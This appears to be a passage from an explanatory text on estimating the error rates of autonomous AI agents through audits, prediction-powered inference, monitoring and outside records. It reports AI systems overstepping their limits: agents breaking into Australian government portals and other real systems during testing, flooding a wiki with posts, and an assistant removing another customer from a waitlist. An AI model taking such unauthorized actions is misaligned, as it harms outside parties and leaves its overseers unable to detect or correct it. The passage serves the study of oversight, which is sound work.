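A few labels can correct a label-free estimate if they come from a random sample of the autonomous cases, which an operator can get through random deferral or later audits. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses such a sample to measure how far off the predictions are.

Let g be the predicted chance that an autonomous action is wrong. It could come from the agent's confidence, a judge or any other model. Let Y be 1 if an audit finds an error and 0 if it doesn't. With N autonomous cases and n random audits, the corrected estimate is

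(average of g over all N cases) + (average of Y − g over the n audits).

Suppose the predicted error rate is 8% over all autonomous cases. In 200 random audits, 11% of the answers are wrong, but the predicted rate for those cases was 7%. The predictions were 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all autonomous cases is 12%. This is higher than the 11% from the audits alone because, according to the predictions, the audited cases were slightly easier than average.

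The correction works even if the predictions g are badly biased. The average of g in a random sample equals, in expectation, its average over all cases, so the two cancel and leave the true error rate. If some cases are more likely to be audited than others, each Y − g needs a weight of 1/p, where p is that case's probability of being audited.

When the audits are a small part of the total, the variance of the estimate is approximately

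Var(g)/N + Var(Y − g)/n,

where Var(Y − g) = Var(Y) + Var(g) − 2Cov(Y, g). The first term is tiny if there are many autonomous cases. The second is small if the predictions separate wrong answers from right ones, because Y − g then varies little.

Suppose there are 20,000 autonomous cases, 200 of them audited, and the true error rate is 12%, so Y has a standard deviation of 0.325. If the predictions g have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.3 with Y, the standard error of the estimated error rate is about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 16%. The audits alone would give a standard error of 2.3 points, so the predictions add very little precision.

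Poor predictions can even make the estimate less precise. If g is unrelated to the errors, subtracting it only adds noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies g by a constant λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the audits, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(Y, g) / (Var(g) × (1 + n/N)).

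For a large N, the variance is then about (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and errors. With predictions, 200 audits are as informative as about 220 audits without them if ρ is 0.3, and about 556 if ρ is 0.8.

A deferring agent will probably be closer to the lower figure if g comes from its own confidence. The agent acts alone only when its confidence is high, so the predictions hardly vary and can't separate its errors from its right answers. A judge whose mistakes differ from the agent's would save more audits.

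Prediction-powered inference can also help detect a distribution shift while a model is in use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to a language model that answers questions, using a few labels from people and many from other models. When the questions changed gradually, this method raised an alarm sooner on average. More accurate labeling models gave tighter limits on the error rate.

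The audits also have to be recent. An operator who audits 200 cases in March and still adds the same 4 points in June is assuming that the predictions are still off by the same amount, and can't check that assumption with June's unlabeled cases.

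## Deployed systems: how unreviewed errors come to light

Even if nobody audits an agent's autonomous actions, some of its errors are eventually discovered. A person it harmed complains, someone finds that a camera or a website's edit history recorded what it did, or its developer reviews old logs. This can take months and often depends on somebody having another reason to look.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

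On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was still training and testing the model and never meant to release it. The company had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It wanted the model to answer from published figures. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

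A deferral threshold based on confidence in the answer could easily have missed this. An agent can be right about a spending figure even if it had no permission to open the file containing it, and a mentor who saw only the figure would have labeled it correct. To catch such errors, the agent has to defer when it is unsure whether it may take an action, or the mentor has to check its steps as well as its answer. OpenAI says the model had trouble finding the information before it took unauthorized actions, so a rule to ask for help when stuck might have brought in a person in time.

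A separate attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, led OpenAI to find the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, Fortune (2026) reported. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It then began to search its records of earlier training and test runs.

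OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened. That date comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

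OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for the last four of the twelve weeks before it told the agency. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company waited because it wanted to give a full account. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 and said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

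The Hugging Face case also led Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it began on July 23 to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

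Here the models' own doubts could have revealed the errors sooner. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. But in each of the three incidents, the model at some point considered that its target might be real. One model then stopped, another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the third continued in all four of its runs. If the software had passed the case to a person whenever a model had this doubt, someone would have learned of all three incidents, although in at least one the model had already gained access by then.

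Random audits would probably have missed all six runs. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. To find errors this rare, a developer has to search all its records, and it helps to know what to look for, as Anthropic did when it searched for signs of internet access.

### Labels that nobody had read

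OpenAI and Anthropic already had the evidence in their logs but hadn't read it, whereas a lender can never recover the label for a loan it refused. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with help from its own AI models, which may overlook some of the same things that the agents did. The review covers tests going back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

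Even a careful reading of a log may not show whether an action was an error. OpenAI's agents retrieved survey statistics from a health agency in Victoria. IT-Online reports that it is unclear whether they should have been able to, because that depends on the agency's access policies. In such a case, only the agency can say whether the action was an error, and only after someone tells it what happened.

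First reports can be wrong too. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials in the Medicare portal, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An operator who closed the case after the first report would have kept the wrong label.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and alerted staff at once. This is weak evidence, since the company already knew about that case. A later case is more informative. OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and its chief strategy officer credited live monitoring, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Still, a monitor that catches one breach might have missed others, and its alerts can't show how many.

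Coding agents often ask the user to approve an action before they take it, and the user's answer can serve as an immediate label. But a user who clicks "approve" without reading leaves the same record as one who checked every line. The operator can estimate how often users catch harmful actions by planting some among the requests, as long as the software blocks the planted ones even if the user approves. Suppose users refuse 12 of 20 planted actions, or 60%, and also refuse 30 harmful actions that the agent itself proposed. The agent then proposed about 30/0.6, or 50, harmful actions, and users approved about 20 of them. This estimate is too low if the real harmful actions are harder to spot than the planted ones. It also leaves out every action for which the agent never asked permission.

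### What outsiders notice

Evidence of an unreviewed error is sometimes in someone else's records. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

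The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents' activity then stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they were right, the company learned of the error months before the public did. The episode was also unusually easy to notice because almost nobody else was posting on the wiki, and the same posts spread over many busy forums might have attracted no attention.

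Complaints depend on someone noticing harm and knowing whom to blame. In August, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) described a case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had the booking they wanted, so they had little reason to complain. The other customer had a reason but could have assumed that the class was full. If the assistant's developer had relied on user ratings, it might have counted this case as a success.

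### School buses in Austin

The school district's cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars passing school buses that had stopped for children. Federal regulators investigated, and Waymo recalled its software. Passing a bus this way usually leaves no sign of an error in the car's own trip record, because nobody crashes and the passenger arrives on time.

A Waymo car that is unsure how to proceed can ask a remote assistant, so deferral could reveal some of these errors. It can't reveal those in which the car confidently misreads the scene and drives on. It also fails if the car asks and the assistant wrongly answers that the bus isn't picking up children. The error is then recorded as the assistant's decision, and an agent that learned from it would treat passing the bus as right. A camera on the bus records the violation whether or not the car asked for help.

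The footage gives a count of errors, but to get an error rate, someone also has to count how often the cars came to a stopped bus and waited. An operator comparing two months needs the rate, because violations can double just because twice as many cars are on the road, and they can stay level while the software gets worse if the number of cars falls by half.

Outside cameras keep recording after a software fix, so they can also show whether the fix worked. Suppose they recorded 20 violations in the ten school weeks before the fix, or two a week. If the fix changed nothing and violations occur independently, there is still about a 14% chance of a week without any, and about a 2% chance of two such weeks in a row. A short period without violations can therefore be falsely reassuring, especially if it includes a school holiday. Cameras on buses also can't show how the cars behave around ambulances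 or crossing guards.

### Random samples of what people viewed

YouTube and Meta face the same problem with posts that break their rules. Moderators find mistakes among the doubtful posts they review, and users report some of the others, but the companies can't tell from these reviews and reports what share of harmful material the filters confidently let through.

To estimate it, the platforms have people label a random sample of viewed content. YouTube calls the result its violative view rate, and Meta calls its version prevalence. The basic calculation is simple:

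1. Draw a random sample of views, including views of posts that nobody has reported.
2. Have people decide whether the content in each sampled view broke the rules.
3. Divide the number of violations by the number of views in the sample.

Because the platform samples views instead of posts, a video with a million views is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one with a thousand. The result therefore measures how often people encounter harmful material rather than how much of it is on the site.

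Such a sample avoids the censoring, as random deferral does, because the draw doesn't depend on the filter's decision, its confidence or whether anyone complained. Unlike a deferring agent, a platform doesn't have to interrupt anything, since its reviewers can label the content after people have seen it. However, the label then comes too late to protect those viewers.

Estimating the rate of rare violations precisely requires a large sample. If reviewers find 20 violations in 20,000 views, the estimated rate is 0.10%, with a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.15%. Halving that interval's width takes about 80,000 views.

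A platform can estimate the violation rate more precisely with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious views more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of views, and these contain half of all violations. Drawing 2,000 of the 20,000 views from this group and 18,000 from the rest lowers the standard error from 0.022 to 0.017 percentage points. The gain is modest because the other half of the violations are scattered among views that look harmless.

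Small labeling mistakes also matter more when the violation rate is low. If reviewers wrongly mark one in a thousand harmless views as a violation, they add another 20 to the count in the example, which doubles the estimate.

Small groups get few labels, as they did in the lender's lottery. If 1% of views are in a certain language, the sample contains about 200 of them. Even if the violation rate there is ten times the average, reviewers should expect to find only two violations and have about a 14% chance of finding none. A platform that wants to know how its filter performs in that language needs a separate, larger sample.

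The sample also leaves out harmless posts that the filter removed before anyone saw them, because those posts have no views to sample. Removal hides these errors as jail does in the bail problem. Appeals reveal only the wrongful removals that posters contest. To estimate the rest, the platform would need a second random sample, drawn from removed posts. If it judged the filter only by the first sample, it could improve the filter's score by removing far too many posts.

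### Comparing the routes

| Route | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside records, such as bus cameras or a wiki's edit history | Confident errors and errors that a mentor approved | Anything in places that the records don't cover |
| Complaints | Errors that hurt someone who notices and knows whom to tell | Errors that please the user or harm someone who can't see the cause |
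| Random audits | Common errors of any kind the auditor can recognize, along with their rate | Rare errors, and errors that look right in the log |
| Searches of old logs | Rare errors of a kind the developer already suspects | Kinds that nobody thought to look for, and actions that the software didn't log |

An operator with two of these routes can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations and a search of the cars' own logs finds 30, with 10 violations appearing in both. The log search found half of the violations the cameras recorded. If it also found half of the others, the total is 30/0.5, or 60. The two routes together found 40, so about 20 remain unseen.

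This calculation, which biologists use to estimate animal populations by catching animals twice, assumes that an error found by one route is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. But obvious errors are often found by both. Suppose there are 100 violations, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each route independently finds 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each route then finds 35, with an overlap of about 18.5, and the formula gives 35 × 35/18.5, or about 66. It misses about a third of the violations, nearly all of them subtle. A random audit doesn't have this bias, provided that the auditor can recognize the subtle violations in the sample.
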